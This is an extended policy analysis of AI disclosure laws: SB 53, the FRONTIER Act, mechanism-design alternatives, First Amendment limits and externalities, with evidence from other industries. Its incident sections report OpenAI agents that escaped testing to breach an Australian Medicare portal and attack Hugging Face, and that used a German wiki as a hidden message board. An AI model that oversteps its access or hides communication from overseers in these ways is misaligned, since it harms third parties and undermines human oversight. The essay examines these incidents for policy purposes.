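Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, is a prominent critic of state AI laws. In his September 18, 2025, statement to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, he urged Congress to override state rules on frontier models. He argued that the burdens of such rules would outweigh any local benefit, and that state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. He wanted CAISI, the federal office that evaluates AI models, and its parent agency to oversee the safety of frontier models instead.

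Thierer argued against state mandates in his testimony but left room for a federal one. He told the subcommittee that Congress could consider "light-touch" federal rules on AI safety, which "could include new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules," as long as any new rule passed a strict cost-benefit analysis. He conceded little, because he did not say what developers should disclose.

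In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) criticized bills then pending in New York and Illinois for their "bespoke reporting requirements" and regular outside audits. They admitted that the duties might not seem onerous, but argued that the costs would add up, especially for smaller laboratories. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked a far stronger measure, a bill that would pause AI development, create a federal AI department and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

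The libertarian Cato Institute is more open to mandatory disclosure than its reputation might suggest. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to hire licensed auditors. Cato wrote that the draft seemed to strike a balance between safety concerns and overly prescriptive review before release. Companies could still build risky models if they planned for the risks, and regulators would have records to consult after an accident. Cato preferred this to the improvised export order that had just taken two Anthropic models off the market. Its reservations were mostly about other parts of the bill. For example, it feared that the industry might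 capture the system for licensing auditors, and that developers might have to give some open-source programmers free access to their models.

Libertarians object much more strongly when the government can act on what developers disclose. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before releasing it. According to *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, the department could then nationalize the technology if it considered certain disasters likely enough. The magazine argued that fewer people would try to advance AI if the government could seize any company whose product was too good.

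### Do reporting costs protect big companies?

Thierer's testimony quotes Jennifer Pahlka, a writer on government reform: "paperwork favors the powerful." Matt Perault makes the argument at greater length in *AI Model Facts*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so has a financial interest in the debate. He argues that when a law punishes inaccurate or incomplete statements, a company has to pay people to check for errors. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a startup may have none. Time the startup's few engineers spend on a report delays its product, and Perault expects the market to become more concentrated as a result.

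Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. Neither Perault nor Thierer estimates the actual burden in dollars, though Thierer cites two articles by the analyst Will Rinehart on the cost of AI bills. An R Street column, *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, warned that SB 53 could "impose heavy compliance burdens".

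Legislators have mostly answered this objection with exemptions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first added a revenue threshold to SB 53 in July 2025 to avoid overburdening startups. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft federal bill used the $500 million threshold from the final version of SB 53 and would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

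Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. In a statement from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin said the bill spared smaller companies by tying coverage to heavy spending on AI research. The bill also has tiers, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter Amuse on X. Large developers would publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier.

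These thresholds address most of the objection because they put the heaviest costs on the companies that Perault expects to benefit from regulation. Reporting is also cheap compared with building a frontier model. If a training run costs $100 million, the hypothetical $2 million for reporting adds 2 percent, which is unlikely to keep a startup out of this market. Perault's criticism is stronger against broad mandates that also cover small developers or companies that only adapt someone else's model.

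Audits could be a more serious barrier. Amuse on X worries that only a few organizations will qualify as verifiers, so a growing laboratory might run out of money while waiting for an appointment. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's investigative office study the market for verifiers every year, but that would not increase their number. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that companies had complained about the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime". A critic could reasonably accept a duty to publish but oppose compulsory audits for this reason.

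Litigation can also make a simple reporting duty expensive. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that OpenAI warned legislators against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 California law that requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The law seemed modest at first, but opponents of new housing learned to delay projects for years by suing over the studies. SB 53 is much less open to such tactics, because only the state Attorney General can sue for penalties and a developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release a model. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote in a blog post that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and other developers already did. This is good evidence that established companies can afford to comply, but it isn't much evidence of what compliance would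 cost a new one.

### Does standard paperwork reveal anything about risk?

Roland Fryer, a Harvard economist and fellow of the conservative Manhattan Institute, accepts that developers know things regulators don't, but he doubts that uniform disclosure requirements will reveal them. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, which the Wall Street Journal published in March 2026, he argued that a regulator can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behavior, and that the company knows this and behaves strategically. He thinks current rules, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, create the same paperwork for every company without revealing which ones are risky.

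A disclosure requirement helps readers tell a careful developer from a careless one only if the careless one finds it harder or more expensive to meet. If each can hire a consultant to write an impressive safety framework for $1 million, both will do so, and readers won't be able to tell from the documents which company is careful.

SB 53 is vulnerable to this criticism. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that the act lets each developer choose its own tests and doesn't stop it from releasing a model that fails them. Some advocates of stricter regulation agree with Fryer about this weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants a stronger federal law, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's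 suspicions. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, published an analyst's complaint that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", as Albergotti reported.

But companies can file the same form and still report different facts. Listed companies all publish accounts in a similar format, and investors can still see which ones are losing money. A duty to publish test results could work the same way if the tests were comparable and someone verified the results. Even unchecked documents can be useful, as when The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework because the framework was public.

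Fryer's evidence also concerns a ban on discrimination rather than a disclosure requirement. He works with companies that stopped using hiring algorithms because they feared liability under an Illinois law against discriminatory hiring by AI, even though, he says, the algorithms chose more fairly than people did. Their experience is a reason to worry about vague definitions and legal penalties, but it doesn't show what happens when a law requires a developer to publish the results of a bioweapons test.

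Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, so an impressive document from a consultant would no longer be enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for this reason. However, a verifier who can find a framework inadequate is enforcing a safety standard, so King's answer to Fryer gives up some of the restraint that made disclosure attractive to market-oriented analysts.

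### Fryer's alternative

Fryer would borrow from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know more than the rule-maker. For example, an insurer may offer one policy with a low premium and a high deductible, and another with the reverse. People who expect few accidents tend to choose the first, so customers' choices reveal something about their risk.

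A regulator could similarly offer AI developers two tracks. On Track A, a developer opens its records to a certified auditor and gets lighter regulation in return, but pays a large penalty if it has hidden a danger. On Track B, it keeps its records private but must pay for all the harm it causes, even if it was careful.

Suppose an accident would do $2 billion of damage. A safe developer has a 1 percent chance of causing one, and a risky developer has a 5 percent chance. The audit costs $10 million and has an 80 percent chance of catching a risky developer that pretends to be safe. A developer that is caught pays a $200 million penalty. For simplicity, assume that developers on Track A don't pay for accidents.

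| Developer | Expected cost of Track A | Expected cost of Track B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $10 million for the audit | $20 million in damages | A |
| Risky | $10 million for the audit and $160 million in penalties | $100 million in damages | B |

The regulator can now tell the developers apart without having known anything about either beforehand. The risky developer also has a reason to improve. If it could become as safe as its rival for $50 million, it could move to Track A and pay $60 million in total instead of $100 million.

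The result depends on good auditors. If they caught only 40 percent of risky developers, Track A would cost a risky developer $90 million, so the developer would pretend to be safe. Ball's 2025 certification plan has the same weakness.

Catastrophic risk causes a further problem because a developer can't pay more than it has. If both developers in the example could pay only $500 million, Track B would cost the safe one $5 million and the risky one $25 million. Both would choose it, so the regulator would learn nothing from their choices. Requiring developers on Track B to carry insurance could help, but only if an insurer were willing to cover the full loss.

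The menu also depends on developers knowing how risky their models are. Frontier developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or sometimes after releasing it. A company that mistakenly believed its model was safe would choose Track A, and the regulator would have to rely on the auditor to find the mistake.

Fryer's plan is therefore an alternative to uniform publication, but it still depends on disclosure. On Track A, an auditor would see far more than SB 53 makes public, while outsiders might see little besides the developer's choice of track. Outsiders might be able to decide from that choice which developers to watch, but legislators would not learn which dangers they needed to address.

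### When does a disclosure duty compel speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, and it protects companies too. Courts are more lenient when the government requires businesses to disclose commercial facts. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to.

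Under *Zauderer*, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of its services. The disclosure requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception, and it can't be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Some appeals courts have also accepted other purposes, such as telling shoppers where their meat comes from. If a requirement doesn't qualify, the government must meet a harder test. For noncommercial speech, it must usually show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

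The Supreme Court limited the lenient *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that the test did not apply because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

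Perault relies on two later decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California, both made before trial. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a duty to assess whether children might see harmful material online, because companies would have had to give opinions about that risk, even though only officials would have seen the assessments. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation policies, because the companies would have had to take positions on intensely debated topics.

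Perault argues that many AI disclosure proposals are unconstitutional for the same reasons, since a developer that predicts future dangers is also giving an opinion on a disputed subject. This is a serious objection to parts of SB 53, but some of the information the act requires is plainly factual, such as a release date, the score on a completed test, or the theft of a model's weights. A summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is more vulnerable because, like the reports in *NetChoice*, it involves judgments about what might happen. A safety case, which SB 53 does not require, would be more vulnerable still, since the developer would have to argue that its model is safe.

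California could reply that whether a model helps people make weapons is a question about a product, while what counts as hate speech is a political question. If a court applied the stricter test anyway, the state could argue that preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest. Either argument could fail, because people disagree sharply about how likely an AI catastrophe is. A court might also strike down only the risk assessment requirements and leave the rest of the act in force.

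At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued partly that the law unconstitutionally compelled it to speak. But a court could decide that case without ruling on whether a state may require a safety framework.

A legislature could reduce the constitutional risk by requiring only facts, such as which tests a developer ran and what they found. That would also make the reports easier to compare, as Fryer's criticism suggests they should be. But the public would lose the developer's explanation of what the results mean, which outsiders often can't work out themselves.

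### The model facts label

Andreessen Horowitz's alternative is a short fact sheet called AI Model Facts. Perault proposes that anyone who releases a new base model, meaning one that other companies can adapt, should have to publish a fact sheet that could include:

- the release date and the date at which the model's training data ends
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
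- links to the terms of service and any content or privacy policies
- scores on well-established, objective benchmarks, if they are uncontroversial and easy to produce

The developer would update the label if it learned that an important item had changed or was wrong. Companies that adapt someone else's model would not have to report how the original developer trained it. Perault compares the idea to registering a website, which requires only a few basic details. Unlike SB 53, his proposal has no revenue threshold, because he thinks a company of any size could afford to fill in such a short label.

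The label would help someone choose a chatbot. A user who knows that a model's training data ends in April will not rely on it for June's basketball results, and one who distrusts Chinese models can avoid them. The label is also probably the easiest disclosure duty to defend in court, since nearly every item on it is a plain fact about the product.

The label would leave out almost everything about catastrophic risk. A developer would not have to publish its safety framework, report incidents, describe its protections against theft, or say whether outsiders had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The benchmark scores could reveal a dangerous capability only if a test for it became standard and uncontroversial, and even then the label would not show what the developer had done about it. The label resembles the short report that SB 53 requires of smaller frontier developers.

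Perault answers that developers could publish more voluntarily and compete to be the most open, as Anthropic did with its safety policy. The label would therefore leave catastrophic risk to voluntary disclosure, which the 2025 transparency index found patchy.

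## Can disclosure prevent harm to people who never deal with the developer?

The openness Perault expects from competition might not make developers careful enough, even if they published everything they knew and every customer believed it. Customers pay for safety that benefits them, but most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic or an attack on a power grid would never have bought anything from the developer.

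Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside a transaction and neither buyer nor seller counts it. Even supporters of market solutions accept that AI has this problem. Tomei and colleagues describe the uncertainty around AI risk as a market failure, partly because nobody prices the externalities. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026), tells fellow conservatives that the market won't correct AI's harms on its own. He rejects heavy-handed regulation and asks for clear rules on transparency, accountability and fair access. But transparency by itself gives a developer no reason to count other people's losses.

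### What informed customers would pay for

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could spend $50 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent. The disaster would do $100 billion of damage to outsiders, so the precaution is worth $300 million a year to them (0.3 percent of $100 billion). It also makes customers a little safer, which is worth $30 million a year to them. The total benefit is $330 million a year, far more than the $50 million cost.

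Now suppose the developer publishes these figures and its customers believe them. They will pay up to $30 million more for the safer service, but the developer would still lose $20 million by taking the precaution, so it doesn't. Disclosure changes nothing here because customers' ignorance was not the obstacle. If the precaution had cost only $25 million, disclosure would have been enough. Whenever the same precaution protects both customers and outsiders, customers buy some protection for outsiders, but too little.

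The economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), proposed taxing people who impose such costs on others. In the example, a tax equal to the expected damage to outsiders would be $400 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the developer would spend $50 million on the precaution to save $300 million in tax. But to set this tax, the government would have to know both probabilities, and no one can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If officials thought the danger was 20 times smaller than it was, the precaution would save only $15 million in tax, and the developer would skip it. So even someone who prefers a tax to rules has a reason to want developers to publish test results.

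In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase doubted that a tax was always necessary. One of his examples was a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbor's crops. If the law is clear about who must pay and the two can bargain cheaply, they will agree on whatever keeps their combined losses lowest, whether that is a fence, fewer cattle or fewer crops. In the AI example, outsiders could pay the developer the missing $20 million and still be $280 million better off. Disclosure would show them that the deal was worth making.

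This bargain fails when everyone is a possible victim. If 300 million people share the benefit equally, each gains $1 a year and would have to contribute about 7 cents. Anyone who spent an hour negotiating would lose more than that, and each person could leave the others to pay. Giving the public a legal right to be free of the risk doesn't solve the problem either, because the developer would need the consent of all 300 million, and any of them could hold out for more money. Coase himself thought government regulation might do better than bargaining when a nuisance such as smoke affects many people.

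### The judgment-proof problem

Lawsuits can lead the developer to take the precaution even when nobody could negotiate a bargain. If the developer had to pay for all the damage to outsiders, the precaution would save it $300 million a year in expected damages.

But a firm can't pay more than it has, which was also a weakness of Fryer's Track B. If its assets and insurance come to $5 billion, it loses at most $5 billion, whether the disaster costs $10 billion or $100 billion. The precaution therefore reduces its expected payments by only 0.3 percent of $5 billion, or $15 million. Economists and lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and Steven Shavell analyzed its incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

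| Liability for harm to outsiders | Extra revenue from customers | Savings in expected damages | Total gain | Does the developer spend $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $0 | $30 million | No |
| Full | $30 million | $300 million | $330 million | Yes |
| Limited to $5 billion in assets | $30 million | $15 million | $45 million | No |

In this example, a firm would take the precaution once it had about $6.7 billion to lose. The problem is therefore less serious for rich developers but doesn't disappear. A firm with $50 billion would spend up to $180 million on a precaution worth $330 million, and less if it expected some victims to fail to prove their case. Disclosure can't solve the problem directly, because publishing a danger doesn't give a firm more money to pay for the harm.

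### Who else could act on the information?

Supporters of disclosure can reply that outsiders have ways to protect themselves besides buying and suing. An article from Stanford Law School says laws like SB 53 rest on the belief that published information will discipline companies through investors, customers and public pressure, though its writer doubts this is enough for catastrophic risk. Regulators, employees and people who defend other computer systems can also use this information.

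In the example, a regulator who read the developer's figures could order the developer to spend the $50 million. Owners of exposed systems might instead spend $40 million on defenses that halved the expected loss to outsiders, from $400 million to $200 million a year, even if the developer did nothing.

Several incidents in 2026 tested these channels. OpenAI's agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own, reached other organizations' systems during training and testing. In June an agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July about 700 agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Agents had also used a dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about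 two months, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, reported incidents months after they happened. All of these incidents were far smaller than the disasters that disclosure laws are meant to prevent, so they are better evidence of how quickly information reached people, and what those people did with it, than of whether disclosure would prevent a catastrophe.

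### People who defend other systems

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released on November 23. The agent, assigned to research medical spending, entered the portal early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team reviewed past agent runs and had recorded the breach by August 12. On September 10 the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.

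Officials found the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

| Stage | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of models during training and testing |
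| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | A reporting deadline |
| From the email to the portal's removal | 5 days | A direct line to the right officials |

If a 15-day deadline like California's had covered the breach, it would have shortened the delay by at least 14 days. But most of the delay probably came before the company noticed the breach, when a duty to report would not have helped. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes OpenAI's later proposal to address this by amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The amendment would be a safety requirement as well as a disclosure rule.

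Even so, the late email helped. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the breach might never have been discovered without it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It had also started monitoring training in real time, and it told New South Wales about a further breach within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported. Australia was still only considering a mandatory reporting law, so publicity and political pressure may have been enough to make OpenAI report faster.

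In the Hugging Face case, the victim informed the developer. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, then disclosed it publicly. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI did not realize that its own models were responsible until after that disclosure. OpenAI made its own public disclosure on July 21. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, it said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened.

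OpenAI later found that the agents had reached more outside organizations than it first reported. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, passed this on to its readers on July 31 in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Defenders in a country with no connection to the attack could therefore learn about the danger within days of OpenAI's first announcement.

A fast private warning is often more useful to a defender than a public report. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help other attackers, and Services Australia's security chief did not want OpenAI to publish anything about the Medicare breach without his government's agreement. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's emergency office, which would not help an agency in Canberra unless someone passed them on.

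At the hearing, Kwon also suggested that Australian organizations invest more in protecting their websites. Coase's analysis partly supports this, since potential victims can sometimes prevent harm more cheaply than the company that would cause it. But Australian taxpayers would then pay to protect themselves from an American company's experiments. It is also much easier to improve a website's defenses than those of a population exposed to a new disease.

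### Regulators and prosecutors

The EU's AI Act gives developers two days to report the most severe incidents to regulators, according to Nolan. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, these reports go to the authorities, not the public, and the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the categories.

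On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but wouldn't say when. OpenAI may have filed it only after Reuters exposed the incident. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack asking whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer. European officials, to whom OpenAI had a legal duty to report, did eventually receive a report.

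American disclosure laws were less useful. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Nolan that the state transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. California's legislators contributed to that gap in 2025 by narrowing SB 53's definition of an incident, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Prosecutors used older laws instead. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face attack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).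 No court has ruled on the claims.

California's case against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own disclosures. The complaint cites OpenAI's published research on how hard its models are to supervise, as well as its admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, so it still did not know the full scope of the problem (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

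OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A company that sees a rival's published research quoted in a complaint has a reason to publish no more than the law requires.

California also had a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI-related venture capital, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn the state's projected budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but other governments might hesitate to act on bad news about an industry that pays so much of their budget.

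### Voters and legislators

Government can act for people who could never negotiate individually with a developer, but voters and legislators must first learn of the danger. The Australian public learned about the Medicare breach in late September, three months after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it, and less than two weeks later Kwon flew to Sydney and apologized (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026).

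The government set up a task force and began reviewing its computer systems. Information Age also reports that the incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. The disclosure affected the political debate, but Australians already distrusted AI. In a poll that August, before they knew about the breach, 44 percent regarded AI as a risk and only 17 percent as an opportunity.

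Australians can't vote for the American officials who oversee OpenAI, so their main leverage is their own government's power over companies that do business in Australia. Many possible victims of a catastrophe live in countries whose governments have less power over these companies. American voters had an indirect way to respond, because Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November.

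On September 4 the three legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). That they sought a voluntary agreement after passing laws on the subject suggests that legislation is a slow way to turn a disclosure into a precaution.

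### Employees and outside investigators

The wiki incident became public through reporters, independent researchers and people inside OpenAI. Reuters quoted unnamed employees who said they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was not a security breach and resembled behavior it had already reported. The company also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software repository, only after others had reported it.

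The employees helped inform the public, but they took a risk, because SB 53 doesn't protect employees who talk to journalists. Stronger legal protection might have led them to reveal the incident sooner, but it would have had to cover reports of events that broke no disclosure law.

Under a voluntary policy OpenAI published on September 16, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, any employee can now formally flag an incident internally, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a target of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation.

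Complex cases have no fixed deadline, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case. Outsiders could therefore wait longest to learn about the incidents that matter most to them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the federal government. If Washington adopted a standard, California's emergency office could accept compliance with it in place of the state's own reporting rules (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*).

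Independent investigators also had limited access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Nolan reports that they had a few days at its offices and examined roughly the week around the attack. Their review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. David Krueger, a computer scientist who campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, pointed out that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. A legal right of access would give them less reason to hold back.

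### Investors

Investors have more influence over a developer than most customers do, but they care mainly about their own losses. Tomei and colleagues express the value of an investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. Harm to outsiders affects this value only if someone makes the company pay for it or it damages the business in some other way.

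In the invented example, shareholders of the $5 billion firm would know from its reports that the precaution saves outsiders $300 million a year. They would still count only the $15 million in expected damages and the $30 million from customers, and would vote against spending $50 million on it.

The California lawsuit could make investors care more about OpenAI's incidents. Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI says it is spending each day on computing to review its agents' past behavior (more than $500,000). The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Shareholders would have more to fear from an order to give up profits or to change how the company trains and tests its models.

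## What has mandatory disclosure achieved in other industries?

Theory can't settle whether investors, workers or officials would act on what AI developers disclose. But other industries have had disclosure laws for decades, and economists have measured what happened after companies had to publish. The results vary widely. Some laws changed how companies behaved, one famous success story was not supported when researchers rechecked the evidence, and a disclosure rule for heart surgery probably harmed the sickest patients.

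### Company accounts

Since the 1930s, most American companies listed on a stock exchange have had to publish regular accounts and other information investors might want. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces these requirements. Free-market economists were among the first to ask whether investors had gained anything from the rules.

In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), George Stigler compared large issues of new shares from 1923 to 1928, before the rules existed, with issues from 1949 to 1955. He measured each share's price against the market average so that booms and crashes would not distort the comparison. In both periods, the new shares lost about a fifth of their value relative to the market in the first year, and Stigler concluded that the SEC had done little for buyers. But in his figures, the later issues had done better than the earlier ones three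 and four years after the sale. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year that he had made errors in his data and read the evidence too harshly.

George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) compared companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had published their sales figures voluntarily before 1934 with companies that started only when the law forced them to. If investors badly needed those figures, the law should have visibly affected the second group's shares. Benston found no meaningful effect. But the second group had already been publishing its profits, so he tested only the value of adding sales figures. And if the law made investors trust the whole market more, both groups would have benefited, and his comparison could not have detected that.

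A 1964 change in the law allowed a better test. Until then, the main disclosure rules covered companies listed on an exchange, but not most of those whose shares traded through dealers, or "over the counter". Congress extended the rules to the larger over-the-counter companies. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares these companies with listed ones that already had to disclose. From when the law was proposed until it took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained 11.5 to 22.1 percent more than the comparison predicted. They also gained about 3.5 percent more than expected in the weeks around the companies' announcements that they had begun to comply.

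Share prices may have risen partly because the law transferred wealth from managers to shareholders, rather than creating it. If disclosure stops managers from diverting $10 million from a company, outside shareholders gain $10 million and the managers lose the same amount. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain was a transfer of this kind. Their result still counts against the view that companies already disclose whatever investors value, because investors paid more for companies that the law had forced to disclose more.

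The effects of disclosure are also hard to separate from those of the institutions around it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, describes how skeptics attribute the success of securities disclosure to such institutions. Shareholders can sue over false statements, and the sums at stake are large enough to make lawsuits worthwhile. Analysts translate technical filings into share prices that ordinary investors can follow, and investors who dislike one company can choose from many others. The paper also cites research finding that international accounting rules brought benefits mainly in places that strengthened enforcement at the same time. A study of hedge funds found benefits from disclosure without government enforcement, but hedge funds have sophisticated customers.

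### Restaurant grades

For years, restaurant grades were the favorite example of a disclosure rule that protects ordinary people. In 1998, after a television exposé of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants A, B or C grade cards to display. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that a restaurant's revenue came to depend on its hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California.

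Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) rechecked the hospital result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They expanded the hospital data and added records of illnesses that the law requires doctors to report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced grades, so illness would probably have fallen without them. They also applied the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading, and found the same apparent improvement. The 20 percent reduction is therefore weak evidence that the grades reduced illness.

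The rise in inspection scores is now harder to interpret too, because inspectors may round up a score to spare a restaurant a B, and the hospital data had been the best evidence that kitchens were cleaner. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) had already examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. In New York, inspectors were so inconsistent that a restaurant's score was a poor predictor of its next, and disputes over grades took up time they could have used to inspect more dangerous kitchens.

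### Toxic emissions

In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress passed a law that made American factories report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The law did not limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures, the Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day its data were first released, after adjusting for overall market movements. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions by more than other companies in the same industries.

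These results are relevant to AI because most victims of pollution are neither customers nor shareholders of the polluter. Investors seem to have reacted anyway, perhaps because they expected lawsuits, cleanup bills or stricter rules, all of which were real prospects for a chemical company in 1989. The figures were useful to investors partly because other laws could make the company pay.

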